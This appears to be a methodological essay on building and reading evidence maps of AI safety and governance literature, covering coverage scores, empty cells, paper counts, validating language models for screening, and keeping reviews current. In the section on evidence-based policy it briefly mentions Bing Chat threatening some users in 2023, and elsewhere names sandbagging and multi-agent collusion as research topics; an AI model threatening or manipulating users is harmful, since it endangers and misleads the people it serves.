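A second coverage map, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), scored 21 laws and other governance instruments against 29 risks. Scores ranged from 0, if the instrument ignores the risk, to 3, if it addresses the risk with provisions and enforcement. The average was 0.64, and Franklin concluded that enforcement mechanisms are nearly nonexistent.

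The average can't support that conclusion, though the individual scores may. An instrument that scored the maximum of 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28 would average about 0.10. If 21 such instruments each covered a different risk, the overall average would still be about 0.10, even though 21 of the 29 risks would be fully covered. The best score that any instrument received for each risk would be more informative.

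The MIT and CSET map is biased toward the United States, the source of most of its documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the map's patterns don't represent AI governance worldwide. Within those limits, the map is a good index. A lawyer can use it to find, within minutes, every enacted document in the archive that has detailed privacy measures.

### How merging and splitting change the gaps

The decisions that create or remove gaps are easiest to see in a small map. In this invented example, a team has found 20 studies of four mitigations and coded each study to one cell.

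| | Harmful answers in tests | Harmless requests refused | Harm after release | Cost to developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External red teaming | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent adversarial testing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output filters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Staged release | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the 16 cells are empty. Nobody seems to have checked whether external red teaming makes models refuse more harmless requests, for example because developers overreact to the problems testers find.

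The team then rereads the definitions and sees that the first two rows describe the same practice, attacks on a model by outsiders. Once the team merges them, the new row has five, one, two and two studies, and the gap disappears because the study that seemed to be missing was listed under the other row.

Next, an adviser asks the team to split "harm after release" into deliberate misuse and accidents. The team agrees and recodes the five studies in that column.

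| | Harmful answers in tests | Harmless requests refused | Deliberate misuse after release | Accidents after release | Cost to developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External red teaming, under both names | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output filters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staged release | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The map now has two new gaps, both for accidents. The share of empty cells was 13% at first, fell to 8% after the merger and is now 20%, although the team has the same 20 studies. The new gap for output filters was almost unavoidable because the original cell held only one study, which could fill both new cells only if it had measured misuse and accidents separately. If it had counted all incidents together, the team would need a column for unspecified harm to keep the study on the map.

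Merging two categories or splitting one is defensible, but each change needs a reason unrelated to the gaps it creates or removes. A merger is justified if the categories' definitions match, which can't be judged from their names alone. Since authors use "red teaming" for different practices, some studies in a row with that label may belong elsewhere. A split is justified if readers would act differently on the two outcomes. Misuse and accidents probably qualify, because identity checks may stop a criminal but won't prevent an honest user's mistake.

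The team should settle the categories during the pilot and record any later changes. It should also publish each study's original terms with the coded data, so that a reader who disagrees with a decision to merge terms can separate them and see which gaps reappear.

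## What counts and empty cells can support

A funder who sees an empty cell in a map may infer from reviewers finding few documents that the topic is neglected and therefore worth funding. Calling the topic neglected assumes both that few documents exist and that more are needed. If those two claims and the claim that the topic is worth funding are each 70% likely to be true given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is only 34% (0.7³).

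A low count is good evidence that few documents exist only if the search had high recall. Suppose two topics have ten documents each, and a search finds 80% of them on the first topic and 20% on the second. The map will show eight documents on the first topic and two on the second, so the second will look neglected.

Whether a topic needs more work depends on the question. Two careful experiments might be enough to settle whether a model can underperform when told to, but how to detect this might still be unsettled after 200 papers. A topic's share of papers can also be misleading in a growing field. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from about 19 to about 417.

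Funding a neglected topic can still be a poor use of money. The funder also needs to know how much harm the work could prevent and whether anyone is able to do it. If only AI companies have the necessary data, a grant to a university may produce nothing.

### Five reasons for an empty cell

| Why the cell is empty | Check | What to do if this is the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work uses other words | Ask someone from another field what they would call the topic, and search for that term | Add the term and search again |
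| The review's rules excluded it | Imagine the best possible paper for the cell, and test it against the eligibility criteria and coding rules | Label the cell "outside scope" |
| The work is unpublished | Ask the organisations that would have the data, and look for mentions of internal tests in system cards | Say so, and consider paying for access instead of new research |
| The combination makes no sense | Ask two specialists to describe a study that would fill the cell | Shade the cell, so that readers don't count it as a gap |
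| No work exists | Run the other four checks, then ask specialists who haven't seen the map to name one study | Report the gap, with the date and the checks |

Nobody can show directly that no work exists, so the team can conclude this only after ruling out the other reasons a cell might be empty. These checks might take an hour or two per cell, which is too long for every cell in a large map but practical for the three or four gaps that the team names in its summary.

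Checking the review's own rules takes five minutes and needs no new search. It is also the most important check for the best-known counts in AI safety.

### Rare risks in the AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues report how many of the Repository's 74 documents cover each part of their taxonomy. Over 75% discuss the safety and failures of AI systems. Only 7% (about five documents) cover multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and 3% (two documents) cover AI welfare and rights. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the range is one to 20. These percentages are approximate because the paper's supplement contains some arithmetic errors, such as listing 65 of 74 documents as 85% instead of 88%.

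Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks may need to pay more attention to the rare categories. The counts support that suggestion because they describe what general frameworks mention. They don't show how much research exists, because the review excluded documents on a single category of risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, deals only with failures that arise between two or more AI agents, so it would probably not qualify, and more reports like it would not change the 7%.

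The team doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly. Its list of included documents has a 2025 entry under Hammond, apparently the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. If so, one of the five documents on multi-agent risks is a specialist report, and only about four general frameworks mention the subject.

The coding rules may also have lowered the count. Coders assigned each risk to only one subdomain, so a framework that treats collusion between agents as a security problem would count under security. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the Repository gained its multi-agent subdomain only in April 2025. Documents coded before then would count towards it only if the team recoded them.

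A search outside general frameworks finds more work on multi-agent risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 AI agent safety benchmarks and found that nine mainly test multi-agent risks, such as collusion and information leaks. None of the 40 covers failures that spread from one agent to the next. A funder would learn more from that narrow gap than from the 7%. Older research covers multi-agent systems in conventional software and earlier forms of AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how far those findings apply to agents based on language models.

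For AI welfare, two of the other reasons probably apply. Some work exists outside general frameworks, such as *Taking AI welfare seriously*, a specialist report that Slattery and colleagues cite. The combination also makes little sense for many frameworks. For example, a guide to the risks of credit scoring need not cover whether the software can suffer, and authors who define AI risk as harm to people will leave the subject out on principle.

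The average of eight subdomains per framework would be worrying if each organisation relied on one framework. Three frameworks that each covered eight of the 24 subdomains at random would together cover about 17. Three real frameworks would probably cover fewer, because frameworks tend to include the same popular risks. But a framework built for a particular purpose may cover only eight subdomains because those are the ones its users need.

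None of these figures can show which risks deserve funding. The Repository doesn't record how likely or how severe each risk is, and Slattery and colleagues say companies and governments still need research on which risks matter most.

### Frameworks that copy one another

High counts need checking too. The Repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a risk that all three mention is counted three times. It also includes two documents led by Wirtz and two led by Bengio. The Repository's domains grew out of the 2022 Weidinger paper, so that paper's risks were bound to fit them.

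Borrowing between teams is harder to detect. In an invented example, risk A appears in 30 frameworks, but 18 of them took it from the other 12. Risk B appears in 15 frameworks, whose teams all identified it independently. Risk A appears in twice as many frameworks, but fewer teams identified it independently (12, against 15).

A team can check whether frameworks identified a risk independently by comparing their original wording for it. Where several frameworks use nearly the same words, or cite the same paper for the risk, the team groups them as one family. It then reports the number of frameworks and the number of families. The number of frameworks still shows which risks a reader of these frameworks will meet repeatedly, but not how many experts independently reached the same view.

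### How "Whose Safety?" counted papers

Only 24 of the 2,182 safety papers (about 1%) in Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?* study people. Whether this shows a gap in the field depends on how Silva and Oduro selected and labelled the papers.

The study started with 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It marked 3,172 as possible safety papers. A second model from the same family then judged whether each of these papers had safety as one of its main goals, which left 2,182.

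To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had an unrelated model repeat the labeling on samples. The two sets of labels agreed well on which papers to keep in the first round (a kappa of 0.89) and on the broad group each paper belonged to (0.83). They agreed less on whether the paper's concern was a main goal (0.46), although that figure is low partly because most papers passed. One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 cases (73%). The published tests don't cover the labels for methods and types of evidence, which the 1% figure depends on. A paper that describes its human participants only in the main text could also go uncounted.

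None of the ten conferences focuses on human-computer interaction, where researchers who study people often publish. The selection also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. Differences in venue may explain part of the contrast with AI ethics, where 10.5% of papers study people. About a third of the ethics papers (some 1,445) appeared at the three ethics conferences, compared with 3% of the safety papers. Those 1,445 could include all of the roughly 444 ethics papers that study people. Comparing the two fields within the machine learning conferences alone would show how much of the contrast remains.

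The counts depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro define it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so most work on discrimination and privacy counts as ethics. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety under a broader definition, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in that class. A reader who considers protecting people from discrimination part of safety could combine the safety and ethics classes, which would raise the share of papers that study people from 1% to about 7% (468 of 6,408).

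The finding that 72% of safety papers fall into three subdomains also depends on how the subdomains are defined. Interpretability, with 761 papers, and biorisk, with one, each count as a single subdomain. If Silva and Oduro had split interpretability into four equal parts, the three largest subdomains would hold about 46% of the papers.

Their main result, that safety research rarely addresses racial harm, is better supported. They acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee that research on race will count as ethics, so they also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, which doesn't depend on how the model sorted the papers. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race described the harm in the language of safety.

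### Why so few studies involve people

Unlike a count, a survey can show why researchers avoid a method. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more research with people than they do now. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), they rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Doubts about whether such research is useful scored 1.2.

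Studies of people can cost far more than computational papers. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000, and another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are only two people's figures, but if a field spent equal sums on both kinds of research at those prices, only about one paper in 300 would study people. A count of papers can therefore be misleading, and 1% isn't obviously low by that standard.

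The survey is better evidence of neglect than the count, because it records what researchers think is missing. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended one conference, and they say that those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research with people. Respondents can also say they would value more of something without having to give anything up for it.

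Some interviewees thought that existing studies of people were too weak to answer their own research questions. One, a policy manager, called the trials of how people interact with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or adding participants to make research look sound. A funder who only wanted to fill the empty cells could pay for research of this kind. One well-designed study would be worth more than ten poor ones, but the map would count it as a single document.

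The respondents also saw less advantage in studying people when a risk was low or in the future. Some cells in a row for human studies should therefore stay nearly empty. For example, researchers can't run a trial of human extinction, though they can study how people hand over decisions to AI.

### When every document counts as one

In a map without critical appraisal, a benchmark result, an expert's opinion and a field study each count as one document. Suppose a cell on whether filters reduce fraud contains three benchmark results, one opinion and one study of a system in use. The cell's count is five, but only the study of the system in use includes observations of fraud.

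The three benchmark results may add very little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected a model's general capability. A crowded cell could therefore contain almost no evidence about harm.

Full appraisal takes longer than most mapping teams can afford, but they can add a few quick marks to each document.

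| Mark | What the coder records | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of evidence | Automated test, participant study, deployed system, formal proof or argument only | A good study and a bad one of the same type look alike |
| Directness | Whether the authors measured the outcome in the column or a substitute for it | Coders may disagree about what counts as a substitute |
| Independence | Whether the developer of the system or method ran the study | An independent study can still be poor |
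| Confidence | High, moderate or low, as in *EvalSafetyGap* | Readers may take a quick impression for a formal grade |

*Whose Safety?* already records the first of these marks for each paper.

A review can also score how thoroughly a document covers a topic. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents, on a scale from minimal guidance to direct and specific measures. The highest-scoring framework gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but direct and specific measures for only 14.5%. Coverage scores don't show whether the measures work.

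Even light marks are open to a reasonable objection, because the strength of evidence depends on the claim. A formal proof is excellent evidence that an algorithm has a certain property, but it doesn't show that people are safer as a result. A ranking borrowed from medicine would put trials at the top, including the badly controlled ones that Bo's interviewee complained about, and interviews near the bottom, although interviews may be the only way to learn how a harm came about. Readers also tend to trust colours, so a hasty mark could be worse than no mark.

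These objections apply mainly to the confidence mark, which requires an overall judgment. The type of evidence and its directness are closer to facts, and a reader can check them against the document. If each takes two minutes to record, a coder could add both to 50 documents in under four hours. A team that also wants to rate confidence should have two people do it separately and publish how often they agreed.

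### Does demanding evidence first favour inaction?

Regulators can misread an empty cell as a reason to wait, just as funders can misread it as a reason to spend money. Several politicians and researchers have called for "evidence-based AI policy", which generally means avoiding strict rules until there is strong evidence of a risk. Casper and colleagues argue that this approach can leave policymakers without the evidence they are waiting for.

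They first argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers prefer to study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements rather than subtle bias. A record of past harm can't include a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. A map of this literature will therefore tend to have full cells where the topic is easy to measure and nobody powerful objects to the research.

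Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. They argue that ignorance may be a reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United Kingdom had one. Their table is itself a coverage map, so it can't show whether the rules have produced useful evidence.

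Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that the measures are a burden. They reply that paperwork is less burdensome than a ban and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. They also recognize that others may fear reporting will lead to stricter rules. They answer that evidence is supposed to influence policy, and that reporting would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers.

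A stronger reply is that the evidence is biased, but nobody knows in which direction. Companies may hide harm, but researchers may also leave a test unpublished because it found nothing alarming. If missing evidence is a reason to act, it is a reason to act on every imaginable risk, and regulators still need a way to choose among them. Process rules don't avoid that choice, because someone has to decide which incidents developers must report. The rules also cost money. Casper and colleagues call the harm from some unnecessary registration "practically negligible", but they give no estimate.

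The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They also supported incident reporting and a registry, but did not say what regulators should do about either.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument on cheap, reversible measures such as registration and incident reports, because waiting does not reduce the ignorance. The reply is more convincing on expensive measures such as compulsory outside assessments. A regulator considering one should first say which findings would change its decision, and set a date for dropping the rule if it produces nothing useful.

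"We found no studies of this risk" describes an empty cell accurately, while "there is no evidence of this risk" could lead a regulator to conclude that the risk is small. A review team can also help by stating why the cell is empty, because the reason affects how it could be filled. If companies have done the work but haven't published it, a duty to disclose could fill the cell, and a research grant probably couldn't. Someone has to pay for a study if nobody has done the work, since there is nothing to disclose.

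## Using language models and keeping a review current

*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) describes a psychiatric review in which GPT-4 screened about 110 records a minute. At that speed, a model could screen the 7,945 titles and abstracts behind the AI Risk Repository in 72 minutes, while one person would need about 130 hours. The paper also cites evaluations in which models did poorly or only moderately well at several screening and extraction tasks. A team therefore has to find out how well a model works on the team's topic and which mistakes would do the most damage.

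### Where models can enter the work

| Step | What the model does | Most damaging error | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search terms | Suggests synonyms | Leaves out a vocabulary that the team doesn't know either | Test the finished string on known papers |
| Finding documents | Searches the web as an agent | Finds mainly prominent documents, by a route nobody can repeat | Save the prompt and pages, and screen the results like any others |
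| Screening | Recommends keeping or rejecting a record | Rejects a relevant document | Measure recall on records that people have coded |
| Extraction | Copies facts into the table | Omits, merges or invents entries | Compare with a person's extraction from the same documents |
| Classification | Suggests a category | Favours one category throughout | Compare with two human coders, category by category |
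| Writing | Drafts summaries | Claims more than the studies support | Check each claim against the charted passage |

Suggesting synonyms for search terms is the safest use of a language model, because the team can discard a bad suggestion within a minute. Having the model write the whole search string is riskier. Moghaddam and Alipour report a test of a model trained on 10,346 search queries from PROSPERO, a register of review protocols. Its searches had a median recall of 85%, and librarians considered them useful as starting points. Results could be worse for a young topic, which has few earlier searches to train a model on.

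Agents can find documents on websites that a fixed search doesn't reach. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. They searched each company's main website, then had agents look for documents on other sites, such as those of subsidiaries. The agents found 82 of the 539 documents in the study (15%).

When a language model extracts data from documents, invented entries are easier to catch than omitted ones. If the model has to give a quotation for every entry, a text search will show whether the quotation appears in the document. To find omissions, someone has to read at least a sample of the documents in full.

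### Validating a model for screening

The test needs a sample of papers that people have coded without seeing the model's answers, and a pass mark set in the protocol. The team can use part of the sample to improve its prompt, but it should keep the rest for a single final test. If the model fails, the team can change the prompt but must retest it on new papers. Otherwise it may end up with a prompt that works only on the papers it has already been tested on.

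Suppose the final test contains 30 relevant papers and the model keeps all of them. Its observed recall is 100%, but a model with a lower true recall could also have been lucky. With a true recall of *r*, the chance of keeping all 30 is *r*³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*r* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The team can therefore be 95% confident only that recall is at least about 90%. If the model had missed one of the 30, the lower bound would be about 85%. To show a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, the model would have to find 59 out of 59.

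The bound is weaker still for papers that use a less common term. If only six of the 30 papers use "disempowerment" and the others use "loss of control", keeping all six shows only that recall for "disempowerment" papers is at least 61% (0.05^(1/6)). A team that needs to find both kinds of paper should set a pass mark for each and collect more papers that use the rarer term.

Finding enough relevant papers by random sampling can take more work than the model saves. If 1% of records are relevant, people would have to screen about 3,000 to find 30. It takes less work to test the model on known papers first and then check a random sample of what it rejects. If the model rejects 1,000 records, and people read a random 300 of those and find nothing relevant, the team still can't rule out eight missing papers, because the sample would miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). If the team has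 found 50 relevant papers, recall could therefore be as low as 86% (50/58).

*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) warns that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when most records are irrelevant. In this invented example, 60 of 1,200 records are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Model keeps** | 54 | 96 |
| **Model rejects** | 6 | 1,044 |

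The model is right about 1,098 records, so its accuracy is 91.5%. A program that rejected every record would score 95% and find nothing. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend publishing the whole table, along with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance:

MCC = (54 × 1,044 − 96 × 6) / √(150 × 1,050 × 60 × 1,140) ≈ 0.54

They also recommend a weighted version that counts a missed relevant study as worse than a wrongly included one. People can still remove the 96 irrelevant records at the next stage, but they may never see the six relevant ones again.

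Teams can test a model on someone else's finished review because the answers already exist, but the test partly measures memory if the model's training data included that review. *GUEST* cites a survey of 29 papers that evaluated language models for selecting studies. Among those that used published reviews as benchmarks, only one reported choosing reviews that couldn't have been in the training data. Kitchenham and colleagues therefore want teams to test models during new reviews and report how much human effort the tool needed.

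### A large test on a settled topic

Moghaddam and Alipour summarise a test of GPT-4 on a review of opioid policies. GPT-4 marked 41,742 of 43,480 articles for rejection, which left 1,738 for people to assess. The estimated rate of false exclusions was zero, with an upper confidence bound of 5%.

The meaning of that bound depends on the denominator, which their summary doesn't give. If the bound applies to the share of relevant articles that the model rejected, recall was at least 95%. If it applies to the share of rejected articles that were relevant, the model could have missed up to about 2,087 relevant articles, more than it kept. Anyone using the result to choose a tool would need to check the definition in the original study.

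Opioid policy also has fairly settled terms, so a relevant abstract will usually contain the word "opioid" or the name of a drug. The test shows how much reading a model might save on a large, well-labelled literature, but it gives little reason to expect the same recall for papers on "gradual disempowerment".

In a living review, one updated at intervals, the later model GPT-4o found all the studies that people finally included. In simulations, it reduced the screening work by 65% to 85%. The same caution applies here because the researchers had refined their prompts for that review. A team working on another topic would have to refine its own prompts and then test them.

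### Tests on AI governance documents

In the MIT evidence scan of mitigations, Saeri and colleagues compared what language models extracted with what they had extracted themselves. The models sometimes made up mitigations, combined separate ones or left some out. They were more useful for recommending a category for each mitigation, because an author reviewed every recommendation and could change it. The paper gives no error rates and doesn't name the models, so a team can't tell from it whether a newer model would do better.

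The MIT and CSET governance map relies on a model much more heavily. According to CSET, the project compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's announcement doesn't report how often the model agreed with the reviewers. Hung and colleagues, who built their study of federal documents on the classifications, say the pilot examined agreement and cost-effectiveness, but they don't give the figures either. Without these figures, readers can't judge how well Sonnet 4.5 performed, only that it came out ahead of the other four models.

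Scoring six documents for 24 risks gives 144 judgements per reviewer, but the sample is still only six documents, all from US jurisdictions, and rare risks may not appear in any of them. For example, none of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mentions AI welfare, so a pilot of six is unlikely to show whether the model can detect that risk.

According to a blogger's summary of the MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 report, the team replaced its five-point coverage scale with a three-point one and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. Hung and colleagues confirm the new scale, whose levels are no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. The blogger also reports that the model still had trouble distinguishing neighbouring stages of an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, and that it depended on explicit terms to recognise a sector.

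A shorter scale is sensible if people can't apply the longer one consistently, but it can also raise agreement without the model reading any better. For example, if a person scored a document 2 and the model scored it 3, the disagreement disappears once both scores fall under "minimal". The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is under way and that it uses spot-checks in the meantime.

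The company study has a better test. After a keyword search, a model judged whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk, and people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, depending on the coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. Saeri and colleagues can fairly conclude that the model was about as consistent with people as people were with one another. The low agreement between people suggests that the task is hard, and agreement can't show who was right. A human reviewer therefore looked at the evidence for every company and risk before the team settled on a result.

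That test began with passages that matched one of 165 search terms, so a company that described a risk in other words would not appear in the sample, however accurate the model was. The evidence for the study's earlier screening step is weaker. A model sorted 13,999 search results, and its recommendations matched 80% of 86 human decisions. Saeri and colleagues don't say how many of the roughly 17 mismatches were relevant documents that the model rejected. They accepted the 80% figure because a person made the final decisions. But that person read the recommended inclusions in full and only scanned the recommended exclusions, so a document that the model wrongly rejected got less attention than one it wrongly kept.

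In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute tested whether models can do a harder task, comparing whole policies. Five models compared the British institute's research agenda with nine other documents on 15 kinds of activity, scoring the similarity of each from 0 to 5. Three researchers also scored two of the nine pairs. The researchers mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, enough to turn "limited overlap" into "largely aligned".

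Even this may understate the errors. The test left out mistakes in extraction, because one model had already extracted the activities from every document and the researchers saw model-written summaries when they gave their scores. But most of the five models were fairly small, and a stronger one might come closer to the human scores. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. That helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if most of them make the same one, such as interpreting "governance" too broadly.

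### What RAISE, GUEST and ARISMA ask for

Three sets of guidance now cover the use of AI in reviews. RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) has the strongest backing. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence support it in a joint position statement, which holds reviewers responsible for whatever a tool contributes. *GUEST* comes from six software engineering researchers, who call its 51 recommendations preliminary. *ARISMA* is a conference paper by two researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who revised their draft after getting feedback from 21 specialists on video calls. This feedback does not imply that the specialists endorsed the final version.

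| Guidance | Who stands behind it | What reviewers should disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE | Four organisations that set standards for reviews | Any AI that makes or suggests judgements: the tool and version, its purpose, and why it is sound for this review |
| *GUEST* | Its six authors | Tool versions, prompts, settings, costs and human effort; for screening, the full table of right and wrong decisions |
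| *ARISMA* | Its two authors | An appendix to the protocol with the task, model, version, prompt, validation, human oversight, stopping rule and likely failures; dated changes |

*GUEST* and *ARISMA* differ on how far a language model may help with critical appraisal. Moghaddam and Alipour allow a model to support appraisal if the team has tested it against human judgements. Kitchenham and colleagues would let it only check appraisals people have made, because software engineering has no agreed instruments for many study types, and without them nobody can measure the model's performance consistently. AI safety also lacks agreed instruments for appraising system cards and forum posts, so the stricter rule suits it better.

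A team that wants its review to satisfy a journal or funder should start with RAISE. The *ARISMA* appendix is easy to copy into a protocol, and *GUEST* is the most useful of the three for deciding what to measure. Even good disclosure has limits, because companies can change the filters and hidden instructions around a model without announcing it, which *GUEST* notes can happen daily or even hourly. The team should save every output, because running the same prompt next month may not reproduce it.

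### Updating by recommendation

The AI Risk Repository has published four versions, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Documents added | Total documents | Risks added, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 200 |

After the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, new documents came from recommendations. By the project's count, people recommended 122 between May 2024 and December 2025, and the team included 31 (25%). The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that anyone can suggest a document through a form or by email. At least one reviewer screens each suggestion, and the project's public spreadsheet records inclusions and exclusions. One author then does all the extraction and coding, and takes unclear cases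 to the team.

Updating a review this way takes few resources and can find documents that the original search missed. Six of the 13 documents in the December 2024 update date from 2018 to 2023, so they already existed when the team searched its databases in April 2024. One is a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The team did not add a 2023 UK government paper until December 2025.

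But recommendations come from people who know about the Repository and probably share its vocabulary. Some will suggest their own work. If nobody recommends a document on a subject for a year, readers can't tell whether one was written. When Saeri and colleagues emailed the companies in their study to ask for missing documents, 173 emails arrived and 16 companies responded (9%).

Repeating the search gives a clearer answer for a stated period. The team runs the same string in the same databases, starting a month or two before the last search date because databases often add records late. It can then compare the number of new documents with the earlier count. Because the old string lacks terms that have appeared since, the team should run it first, for comparison, and then run a version that includes them.

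The two methods work well together. The team can test the original search string by checking how many of the 31 recommended documents it would have found. If it would have found only ten, repeating the search unchanged would miss most documents of the kind that users care about. A small team could reasonably accept recommendations at any time and repeat the search once a year.

Regular update schedules are hard to keep. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository team planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it published only two that year. The repository's reported totals are also inconsistent. The December 2025 announcement gives over 1,700 risks near the top, but its standard description further down still gives 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The approximate numbers of added risks sum to 1,870, but the current total is 1,725. Rounding may explain the difference, or the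 team may have removed some entries, which a log of removals would show. Anyone citing a living review should give the version number as well as the year.

### When a category or a model changes

Adding a category late can make its count misleading. The team had already coded 56 of the Repository's 74 documents when it added the subdomain for risks from interacting AI systems, which now covers about 7% of the documents, or roughly five. If all five were among the 18 documents that people coded after that, the subdomain's share of those 18 would be 28%.

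A team can add a new category without recoding everything. It can keep the old codes in their own column and search the papers' original wording for signs of the new category, such as "collusion" or "multi-agent". It should also look through the categories where such entries probably ended up. Two people then judge the candidates by the new definition, without seeing the old codes.

Suppose the database has 1,100 old entries. The team uses search terms to find 60 candidates for the new category and moves 18 of them. It also checks a random 200 of the other 1,040 and finds one more that belongs there. That suggests about five such entries among the 1,040, few enough to leave alone if the team reports the estimate. If it had found ten in the sample, the search terms would have missed about 50, and the team should recode all the old entries.

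A language model can do the first pass over all 1,100 entries. This is probably one of its best uses in a living review, because the entries are short, the definition is new to everyone, and people can check every move the model proposes. They also need to check a sample of the entries it would leave in place.

A new model, like a new human coder, may code the same documents differently. Before switching, a team should run the old and new models on the same 100 documents and publish the differences. If the new model finds 20% more coverage of privacy in those documents, a similar rise in the next edition is not evidence that the law has changed. The same applies to a new scale. The governance map went from a five-point scale to a three-point scale between its October 2025 and April 2026 editions, and someone comparing the two could mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in governance.

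Human coders also drift, so at each update the person coding new entries should recode 50 old ones without seeing the earlier codes. Low agreement with the earlier codes would mean the coder now reads the categories differently, and the team should fix that before reporting any trend.

### Declaring a review out of date

A review should state on its first page the date of its last search and a date after which readers should treat it as a historical record. For young AI safety topics, a year from the last search is a reasonable default, although no research supports that number. The figures in *Whose Safety?* imply that about 1,260 of its 2,182 papers date from 2025, so a search at the end of 2024 would have missed more than half of the set.

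Some parts of a review go out of date faster than others. A list of definitions remains useful for years, because people still cite the old documents. A ranking of topics can change within a year. A single new paper can make a statement that no studies exist false in a day, so the team should check its named gaps more often than anything else. Searching for new papers on three or four gaps takes an afternoon every three months.

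The main reasons to treat a review as out of date before its expiry date are a new term that much of the field has adopted, a new study in a cell listed as empty in the summary, and a change in the systems under study that makes the old tests irrelevant. For instance, if a review covers sandbagging tests on models that developers have since withdrawn, readers may learn little from it about the models' successors. The team can also set a numerical trigger, such as updating the review or marking it as out of date when a repeated search in one database finds new documents equal to more than a fifth of those already included.

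Marking a review as no longer updated takes ten minutes, but teams often don't do it because the funding has ended and nobody is responsible. The protocol should name the person who will add the notice. In the notice, the team should say that it has stopped updating the review, give the last search date, and list any conclusions it already knows are wrong. The team should keep old versions online because other reviews will have used their counts.
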